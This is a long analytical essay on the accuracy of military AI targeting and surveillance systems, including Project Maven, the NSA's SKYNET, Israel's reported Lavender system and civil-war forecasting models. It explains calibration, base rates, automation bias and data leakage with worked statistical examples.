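Maven's first algorithms examined each video frame separately. At 30 frames a second, a detector that misses an object in one frame out of ten will lose it in three frames every second on average, so the box around the object may blink on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts in Somalia found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. They also complained that the software picked up everything. Developers had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the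 person's shoulder.

A separate Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur converted each box into map coordinates. Analysts corrected the mistakes, and their corrections helped improve the algorithm. In the later Smart System, a user can choose a detection as a possible target, send it up the chain of command for approval, pass it to a firing unit and store the damage assessment.

### Accuracy in the first deployments

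Shanahan's team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80%. A gain that large suggests that distribution shift caused much of the original error, because a few days of local video could do little to fix a basic weakness in the method. The gain is also consistent with the radar experiments, where images from the right place helped far more than images from elsewhere. But the 80% figure applies to one site, and it is not publicly known whether the team tested each update on video it had kept out of retraining. If it reused the same footage, some of the measured gain came from data leakage.

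Accounts from users were less favorable. Shultz and Clarke report that early detections were only about 50% accurate and that attempts to retrain algorithms at remote bases met many technical problems. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half its detections were wrong even after a Maven contractor persuaded them to try again. These accounts may concern different sites and units, so they don't necessarily contradict Shanahan's figures, but they suggest that 80% was a good result from one place.

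The software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and trees as people in Afghanistan, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. But during a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike. The software took less than one second when it was later run on the same video. These cases show that the software can catch things people miss, but not how often it does.

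### New terrain, snow and damaged tanks

The models' accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is a case of covariate shift. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. Snow can cover a vehicle's markings and outline, and it changes the vehicle's contrast with the ground, which a network may have learned to rely on in the desert.

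The algorithms also failed to recognise tanks, and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. Even in good weather, the developers would have needed labelled examples of damaged tanks to fix this.

The US moved satellites, collected new images and had its contractors retrain the algorithms on pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and scores began to recover. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes companies retraining algorithms overnight, but told The Wire China that the recovery as a whole took time. The difference matters in a war's opening days because a retraining run may take one night, but collecting and labelling the images it needs can take much longer and cannot start until the enemy appears.

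Weather continued to cause problems after the first winter in Ukraine. According to Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, timed to coincide with exercises. At sea, spray on a drone boat's single lens could make an algorithm lose the ship it was tracking. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy on Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection effort that began in 2023.

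### What the 2024 figures leave out

In 2024 Bloomberg published the accuracy figures for Maven that people still quote most often. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. In poor conditions such as snow, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are outdated because the developers have retrained the algorithms many times since. Neither the NGA nor the Army appears to have published comparable figures, and the official figures from 2026 cover how many people use the system and what it has replaced.

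The gap between 60% and 84% is too large to be chance unless the test was very small. With only 50 independent cases for the software and 50 for the analysts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points, less than the measured 24. The result is hard to interpret because the Pentagon has not disclosed what it tested. The images might show tanks in open desert or people under trees, and the classes might be as broad as "vehicle" or as fine as "T-72". It is also not public whether the analysts saw the same images as the software, or how long they had. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline.

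The missing scoring rule may matter most. Suppose 100 tanks stand in an area of 1,000 square kilometres and the software finds 60 of them, which could be called 60% accuracy. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate the software would also produce 10,000 false detections in this area, and its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, would be about 0.6%. If 60% was instead the precision, only four detections in ten would be false, but the figure would not show how many tanks the software had missed.

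Maven's supporters argued that comparing it with a person is unfair, because no team of analysts could search so much territory. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) similarly says that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of using the software as a first filter, provided someone has time to check what it flags.

### The missile detector that was confidently wrong

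In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the failure of an experimental target recognition program. Developers had trained it on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. No enemy or bad weather was involved. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

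A later account in Air Force Times refers to 25% accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test with a changed input. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show how much each change reduced accuracy. The number of test images is not public.

The change in viewing angle alone could have greatly reduced the detector's performance. A ten-metre missile standing upright on its launcher appears about 8.7 metres long from 30° above the horizon, but only as a small circle from directly overhead. If the missile lies flat and points towards the sensor, it appears five metres long at 30° and ten metres long from overhead. The radar network trained without steep-angle examples of certain vehicles had a similar problem.

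### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A detector that is right only 25% of the time can still be well calibrated if its confidence averages 25%, and an analyst would then know to treat its output as a weak hint.

The table uses invented numbers that reproduce Simpson's two percentages. A detector makes 200 detections on images like those it trained on and 200 on images taken from a new angle, with the same confidence scores on both sets.

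| Stated confidence | Detections in each setting | Correct, familiar angle | Correct, new angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 114 (95%) | 33 (28%) |
| 85% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 13 (22%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 4 (20%) |
| Average 90% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 50 (25%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the confidence bands, weighting each band by its number of detections:

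$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in band b and n is the total. The error is zero at the familiar angle and 65 percentage points at the new one. Suppose a unit double-checks only detections with less than 80% confidence. At each angle, 180 detections would skip the check, of which 165 are right at the familiar angle and 46 at the new one.

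A toy detector that looks only at apparent length shows how good calibration can break down. At the training angle, missiles look 8 metres long on average and other vehicles 4 metres. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and they are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability p that an object of apparent length x is a missile satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{8-4}{2^2}\left(x-\frac{8+4}{2}\right) = x-6.$$

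At the training angle, this rule is perfectly calibrated. An object that looks 8 metres long gets an 88% probability of being a missile. A 12-metre lorry pointing towards the sensor, seen from 30° above the horizon, looks 6 metres long and gets a sensible 50%. From directly overhead, the same lorry looks its full 12 metres long and gets 99.8%. The rule measures how far the object lies on the missile side of the dividing line, not whether the training set contained anything similar. Many neural networks share this weakness, because their last step compares scores for the known classes and converts them into probabilities that must add up to 100%.

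Label shift can also make a detector's confidence scores wrong. If missiles made up half the training images, the detector might give an image a 90% probability of showing a missile. Where only one object in a hundred is a missile, the same image should get a probability of about 8%.

Developers often correct overconfidence by rescaling a network's scores until they match its accuracy on held-out images. Rescaling would not change the scores in the table, which already match at the familiar angle. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested rescaling and other methods on ordinary photographs that they had blurred or otherwise corrupted. Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption increased, and rescaling on clean photographs gave little protection. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave the most protection, probably because those predictions tend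 to differ on unfamiliar images.

A small number of labelled cases from the new setting can expose a failure as large as that of Simpson's program. A detector that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting ten or fewer of 20 independent cases right. Simpson's program would typically get about five right. Correcting its scores would take many more cases, and the program would still be wrong three times out of four.

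### Speed, staffing and skilled users

These failures contrast with a large reported gain in efficiency. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the development events, concludes that the system's impact is significant.

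The comparison measures labour, not whether the 20 people chose targets as accurately as the 2,000. It also sets an exercise with practice targets against an invasion, and networks and sensors improved in the two decades between them. Probasco attributes much of the gain to the flow of data. Army fire support staff had previously lacked easy access to satellite images and had handled requests, approvals and the choice of munitions by hand. The new platform put these steps in one place and highlighted images for analysts to review. Probasco judged that building it was "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one".

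The users' skill was just as important. The contractor who revived Maven in Somalia understood the work of drone analysts and helped them adjust how they used the software. Engineers from the companies worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments. Operators also learned to switch the algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. A Pentagon strategist had told Allen in 2017 that the technology would be of limited use without trained people and ideas about how to use it. This helps explain how the platform saved so much labour even though its detectors were right only about 60% of the time.

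Users' ability to keep catching mistakes depends on how much time they have. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), and Manson warns that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told Hendrix that people used to act at six points in the cycle leading to a strike. According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers took over at three of those points with the Smart System and a person only supervised at one, although a commander still made the final decision to strike.

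## Suspicion scores for people in SKYNET and Lavender

An analyst can often check one of Maven's detections by looking at the picture, but scores for people are much harder to check because membership of an armed group isn't visible in a phone record. SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), ranked mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of known al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender, an Israeli military system, reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, though the Israeli military denies this. In populations this large, even a tiny error rate can put thousands of the wrong people on a list.

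### From phone records to a courier score

Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. NSA analysts had attributed a handful of phones to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, and they wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. So they searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, instead of tracing calls outward from known suspects.

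The analysts used metadata, such as when and where a phone connected to the network, not what people said. They reduced each phone's record to 80 features. One simple measure was the number of different cell sites a phone had used, and the couriers' phones moved around more than typical ones. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists other behaviours of interest, including repeated visits to certain places, receiving calls without making any, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off.

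The first detector averaged the known couriers' features and scored all other phones by their distance from that average. It had to flag 20% of ordinary phones to find half the couriers. When it used only the features for outgoing activity, it had to flag 43%, which is hardly better than the 50% expected from picking phones at random.

The analysts then tried a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the features, such as whether the phone used more than a certain number of cell sites. The algorithm trains each tree on a random selection of the examples and features, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Trees can detect combinations, such as a phone that travels a lot but rarely makes calls, that a score based on distance from the average may miss.

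The random forest found half the couriers with a false alarm rate of 0.18%, meaning that 0.18% of ordinary phones scored above the threshold. To get more training examples, the analysts searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added mobile numbers from the matching reports. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, but the model still missed half the couriers.

### Testing on seven couriers

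The analysts had just seven known courier phones. They held out each one in turn, trained the random forest to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked how the held-out phone scored. They assumed the randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised this design in comments to Ars Technica reported in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He said that there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test a model, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit".

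The second criticism does not seem to apply to the seven couriers, since the analysts held each one out. It may apply to the ordinary phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the phones used to measure the false alarm rate were separate from those used in training. If they were not, the reported rate is probably too low. The assumption that random phones are innocent distorts the rate much less. If there were 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.18 couriers on average.

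Ball's point about the number of couriers is harder to answer. With seven scores, a 50% miss rate puts the threshold at about the fourth-highest one, so the false alarm rate depends largely on how one courier's phone happened to rank. If the model found four of the seven, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%. Even that interval assumes the seven cases are independent, but when the analysts grouped phones by similarity, the couriers' phones mostly stayed together, which suggests a few people with shared habits. A model trained on six of them may detect the seventh and still miss couriers who work differently. The analysts also compared several models on the same seven phones, which favours any model that happened to rank those phones highly by chance.

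The improvement to 0.008% is uncertain because it rests on eight false alarms in a test on 100,000 phones, and chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 16. Some of the new examples may not be couriers, since a phone number can appear in a report containing the word "courier" without belonging to one. The analysts kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so they chose the new examples partly by the behaviour the model was meant to discover. The extra data also slightly worsened the average reciprocal rank of the held-out couriers, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

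### Precision among 55 million phones

The false alarm rate is the share of non-couriers' phones that the model wrongly flags, and nearly all of the 55 million phones belonged to non-couriers. At a rate of 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag 99,000 phones. The number of couriers is not public. If there were 100 and the model flagged 50 of them, its precision, the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers, would be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At a rate of 0.008%, false alarms would fall to 4,400 and precision would rise to about 1.1%, or one in 89.

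In general, let π be the base rate, meaning the share of true cases in the population. If the model finds a share s of the true cases and flags a share f of everyone else, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}.$$

When true cases are this rare, precision depends heavily on how many there are:

| True couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
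|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 100 couriers, half the list would be correct only if the false alarm rate were about one in 1.1 million. A test on 100,000 phones cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could be about 0.003%, which would mean 1,650 innocent phones flagged in the full population.

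The analysts could also look only at the highest-scoring phones. Of the top 500, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. At 33 times the rate expected by chance, high scorers did resemble phones that already interested the NSA, but the reason for that interest could have been anything. The extra phone numbers used for training came from the NSA's own reports, so if some of the 21 were among them, data leakage inflated the result. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travelled a lot.

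Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest score of anyone whose phone had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts labelled him both a member of al-Qaeda and an Al Jazeera employee. Spyscape's *SKYNET* reports that Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. He often travelled to conflict areas to report, and a model built on movements and call patterns could easily confuse a journalist like him with a courier.

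### Leads or targets

The main reply to Ball is that SKYNET produced leads for analysts, not a list of people to kill. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists "analytic triage" as the last of the program's three stages. Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether anyone had used the output as a basis for targeting. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, such a program was more likely one intelligence source among several. No public evidence shows that SKYNET led to a killing.

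The reply is partly right. If there were 100 couriers, a phone picked at random would have a one in 550,000 chance of belonging to one. For a flagged phone the chance would be one in 89, more than 6,000 times higher. That could justify looking at more records, but not treating someone as a courier. At an hour per phone, one analyst would also need more than two years to follow up the 4,450 flagged phones, and about 50 years for the 99,050 flagged at the higher false alarm rate.

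Later reporting has added little about how the US used the scores. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American whose lawyer alleged that the US had tried to kill him, sued, but the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed the case. The NSA did not answer Spyscape's questions about whether it still used SKYNET or a version of it.

### Two accounts of Lavender

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used the Lavender system to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), the system scored people from 1 to 100, and its training data included civil defence workers, such as rescue crews.

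Abraham's sources said that before the army approved wide use of Lavender, intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged about 90% of the markings correct. Officers were under pressure to supply targets, and Ynetnews reports that one told Abraham commanders were always asking for more. After approval, according to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a marking. One source called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

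The Israeli military rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF stated that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A longer statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because that person is in the database. It also states that a second officer must approve the identification and that a commander decides whether to strike. The statement describes another tool, Habsora or "the Gospel", as suggesting buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate.

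UPI (2024) questioned how much difference it makes to call Lavender a "database". Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members would amount to a list of potential targets. The military describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. These descriptions could both be true if officers under pressure broke the rules or followed them only in form, but the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. Neither side has published the model, the sample or the scores.

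In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, responsibility would shift from hurried analysts to the people who set the threshold, but we still wouldn't know how accurate the system was at that threshold.

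### What a sample of 300 can support

If the army checked 300 randomly chosen marked people and found that 90% were marked correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 87% to 93%. Among 37,000 marked people, that would mean between about 2,500 and 5,000 wrong markings, with 3,700 as the best estimate. The army reportedly sampled only people the system had marked, so the 90% figure is the system's precision and doesn't measure how many militants it missed.

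The interval covers only sampling error. "Correct" here means that a reviewer agreed with the marking, probably after consulting some of the same intelligence as the system. If that intelligence was wrong, the reviewer and the system would both be wrong, and the check would count the case as a success.

The result also holds only for the population, label definition and threshold in use when the army drew the sample. In a hypothetical example, a model screens 100,000 people, 10% of whom belong to an armed group. It finds 80% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

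| Situation | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Same model, new population with 1% members | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| Lower threshold: finds 90% of members, flags 3% of others | 9,000 | 2,700 | 77% |
| Narrower definition: a quarter of the 8,000 no longer count | 6,000 | 2,900 | 67% |

The second row is a case of label shift, and more than half of the model's alarms are now wrong. An army would have this problem if it validated a model on a group with many suspects and then used it on the general population. People may also change their behaviour. In Pakistan, the NSA was interested in people who swapped SIM cards and often turned off their phones, but many civilians may do both in a war zone with little electricity and many displaced families.

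The lower threshold adds 2,800 people, of whom only 1,000 are members. Precision among the additions is therefore 36%, well below the overall average of 77%. This difference matters if, as Abraham's sources suggest, commanders wanted more targets than the system was supplying.

Changing the definition of the label can change which results count as errors, even if every score stays the same. A civil defence worker employed by the Hamas-run government might count as "Hamas" in a training set and still be a civilian. The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people directly taking part in hostilities. If the training data included civil defence workers as Hamas, the model learned a broader category than the one in the rules. A reviewer using that broader category would mark the model's resulting mistakes as correct.

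SKYNET has the same problem. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Facial recognition doesn't solve this either. The Lieber Institute notes that a system that correctly identifies someone still cannot assess whether that person is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered.

Any of these changes therefore requires a new sample, reviewed by people who apply the current definition and have access to independent evidence. The review need not take long. At an hour per case, one analyst could carefully review 300 cases in 300 hours, or under eight working weeks. By comparison, looking at all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours.

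### Automation bias in experiments

Armed forces usually answer concerns about such errors by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can weaken that safeguard. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

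Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could then switch answers. People with the least AI background switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as over-reliance by people who know just enough to feel confident, though switching was sometimes the right choice.

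Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

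The cadets also switched more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to tell users how well a system has been validated.

The study is less informative about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the published total of 516 trials seems to include those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 524 trials in all. Those cadets had no reason to change their answer, so counting them as rejecting advice would greatly inflate the figure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their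 measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets may not represent serving soldiers either. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is probably unusual for the military at present. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, so training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

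Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In a simulation in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants distinguished enemy fighters from civilians, then reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. But the Australian Army Research Centre found in realistic simulations that users did not necessarily give any weight to a decision-support tool's data.

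*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the experimental work closest to Lavender, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and published as *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

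This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines, and Shereshevsky rightly complains that many legal scholars assume it without testing it. But approving fewer strikes overall doesn't show that participants noticed which recommendations were wrong. The added detail made them more willing to approve strikes, which helps only if the recommendations are sound. One reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. An officer reviewing hundreds of names during a war faces different pressures, and one Israeli soldier quoted in the London Review of Books said, "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism."

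### Why a quick review may miss the errors

A reviewer can correct a model only with information the model lacked or misused. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are wrongly marked, and 20 of those 100 are women, checking that each target is male removes the 20 women but leaves the 80 wrongly marked men. Precision rises from 90% to about 92%. Spending longer on the check would not help, because the wrongly marked men would still pass it.

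High accuracy can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who sees nine correct markings for every wrong one gets used to accepting them. At 20 seconds per case, the reviewer would see 180 cases an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked, and would usually never learn which.

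More cases also mean more errors, even if reviewers stay just as careful. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If a tenth of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught half of those, they would miss 5 errors a year with the human process and about 900 with the AI system.

When few of the people flagged are real targets, even an excellent reviewer can leave mostly innocent people on the list. Suppose an analyst reviews SKYNET's 4,450 flagged phones, 50 of which belong to couriers, and judges 95% of the couriers and 95% of the innocent people correctly. About 48 couriers and 220 innocent people would remain on the list, so more than four in five of those remaining would be innocent.

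## Forecasting the outbreak of war

Researchers who try to predict civil wars have more examples than the seven couriers used for SKYNET, but still very few. One widely used dataset has 115 outbreaks in 7,140 country-years (one country in one year), a rate of 1.6% (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, 2018). In 2016 the same team reported a machine-learning model that seemed to predict outbreaks far better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared when other researchers removed data leakage from the test. Some forecasters now record their predictions before the events happen. Their models do well on wars already under way but badly on new ones.

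### Why past wars are a poor guide

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, explain why decisions to go to war produce so little training data. A war contains many decisions to use force but only one decision to start it. The enemy is usually new, and older records may not fit the current situation. The causes of war can also change abruptly. The end of the Cold War sharply altered the worldwide pattern of civil wars, so a model trained on the decades before 1989 may do badly on the 1990s.

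The 115 outbreaks also provide fewer than 115 independent examples, because conflicts cluster in space and recur over time. If fighting in one country sets off wars in two of its neighbours, the dataset gains three outbreaks that share an origin.

Warnings can also distort the data used to retrain a model. If a model flags a country as at risk of war and mediators then prevent one, the warning counts as a false alarm. A model retrained on that year's data learns to treat the danger signs as harmless.

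Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. If 100 country-years look identical on every available measure and ten of them end in war, the best possible forecast for each is 10%, because no algorithm can pick out the ten from those measures. Better intelligence might identify them, but not if the leader who will give the order hasn't decided yet.

### Accuracy and rare events

If war breaks out in 1% of country-years, a model that always predicts peace is 99% accurate but never gives a warning. In 1,000 country-years with 10 outbreaks, a model that catches 8 of them and raises 40 false alarms makes 42 mistakes. Its accuracy is only 95.8%, although it is plainly the more useful model.

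Researchers therefore prefer measures of ranking. The most common is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen outbreak gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful year. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare outbreaks are, so a model with a good score can still produce a list of mostly false alarms, like SKYNET's. A stricter measure, the PR-AUC, averages precision over all possible thresholds. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC of about the base rate, which is 0.016 for the civil-war data.

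### The random forest and its critics

*Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data* (2016) tested a random forest, the method SKYNET used, against three versions of logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Muchlinski and colleagues reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of twenty civil war outbreaks in the years after its training data ended, while logistic regression predicted none.

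Two critiques reached the journal *Political Analysis* independently in 2017 and grew into its first replication forum, as its editor, Gill (2019), describes in *Adventures in Replication*. One was Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*. In cross-validation, a developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and holds out each in turn for testing, as the NSA did with its seven couriers' phones. Developers can use it to estimate a model's error or to choose its settings. If they use the same round for both, the score is too high, as with any test set that is also used to select a model.

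Neunhoeffer and Sternberg showed that balancing data before cross-validation can inflate a model's scores. They generated 2,000 artificial cases, 5% of them positive, with 90 features of random noise. A proper test gave scores close to guessing, but the scores rose well above that when they discarded most of the negative cases before cross-validating. This is partly because guessing has a PR-AUC of 0.5 on the balanced data, compared with 0.05 on the original data.

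They then trained the civil-war forest on data from 1945 to 1989. Its PR-AUC was 0.43 on the training years and 0.07 on 1990 to 2000. The later score is about four times better than guessing, but far below the performance originally claimed. They also found that the published code drew 737 probabilities at random from the predictions for the training data and matched them to the later cases, instead of making predictions for those cases.

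In reply, Muchlinski and colleagues said that a team member had posted the wrong files and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test, got similar results and stood by their findings. They also objected that 1989 was a particularly bad year to split the data. This is a fair point about how the two tests compare, though a forecaster in 1989 would have had to split the data there. They cited two other papers with similar results. Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood had found in 2017 that forests beat logistic regression, and Wang (2018), the forum's other critic, had reached an AUC of 0.94 with another method based on decision trees.

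### How the answers leaked into the test

Those two papers turned out not to be independent evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers on civil-war prediction that had published their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex machine learning was better than logistic regression. Colaresi, Mahmood and Wang had all reused a dataset from Muchlinski's team, who had introduced the leakage while preparing it.

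Many values in the dataset were missing, such as the share of a country's economy that came from agricultural exports. Muchlinski's team filled the gaps with software that estimates a missing value from the other columns. According to the appendix to an earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the team's mistake was to fill in the training and test data together and to include the outcome, war or peace, among the columns the software used. The software therefore gave peaceful years one typical range of values and war years another. The two groups' values for agricultural exports overlapped considerably in the original data, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

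A random forest could then infer the outcome from the filled-in values. The leak helped the forest more than logistic regression because a forest can learn that peaceful years fall within a narrow band, while logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as a feature increases. The leak was also very large, since over 95% of the values in the later test set were missing and 70 of the 90 features had no real values there.

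Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data containing one feature, which was on average one standard deviation higher before war than before peace. With equal numbers of war and peace cases, no rule can be right more than 69% of the time without information leaked from the test data, and this limit drops to about 51% when 95% of the values are missing. But when they filled in the missing values in the training and test data together, measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

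The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had a different problem, because some of its features could reveal whether a war had begun. These included the estimated duration of a war, which is blank unless there was one, and counts of ongoing wars from other datasets. The paper also shuffled the years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a model could train on 1995 and be tested on 1985.

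The table gives the scores before and after correction. All are AUCs except those in the last row. The last column gives the score of the best logistic model at each stage.

| Paper | Machine learning | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
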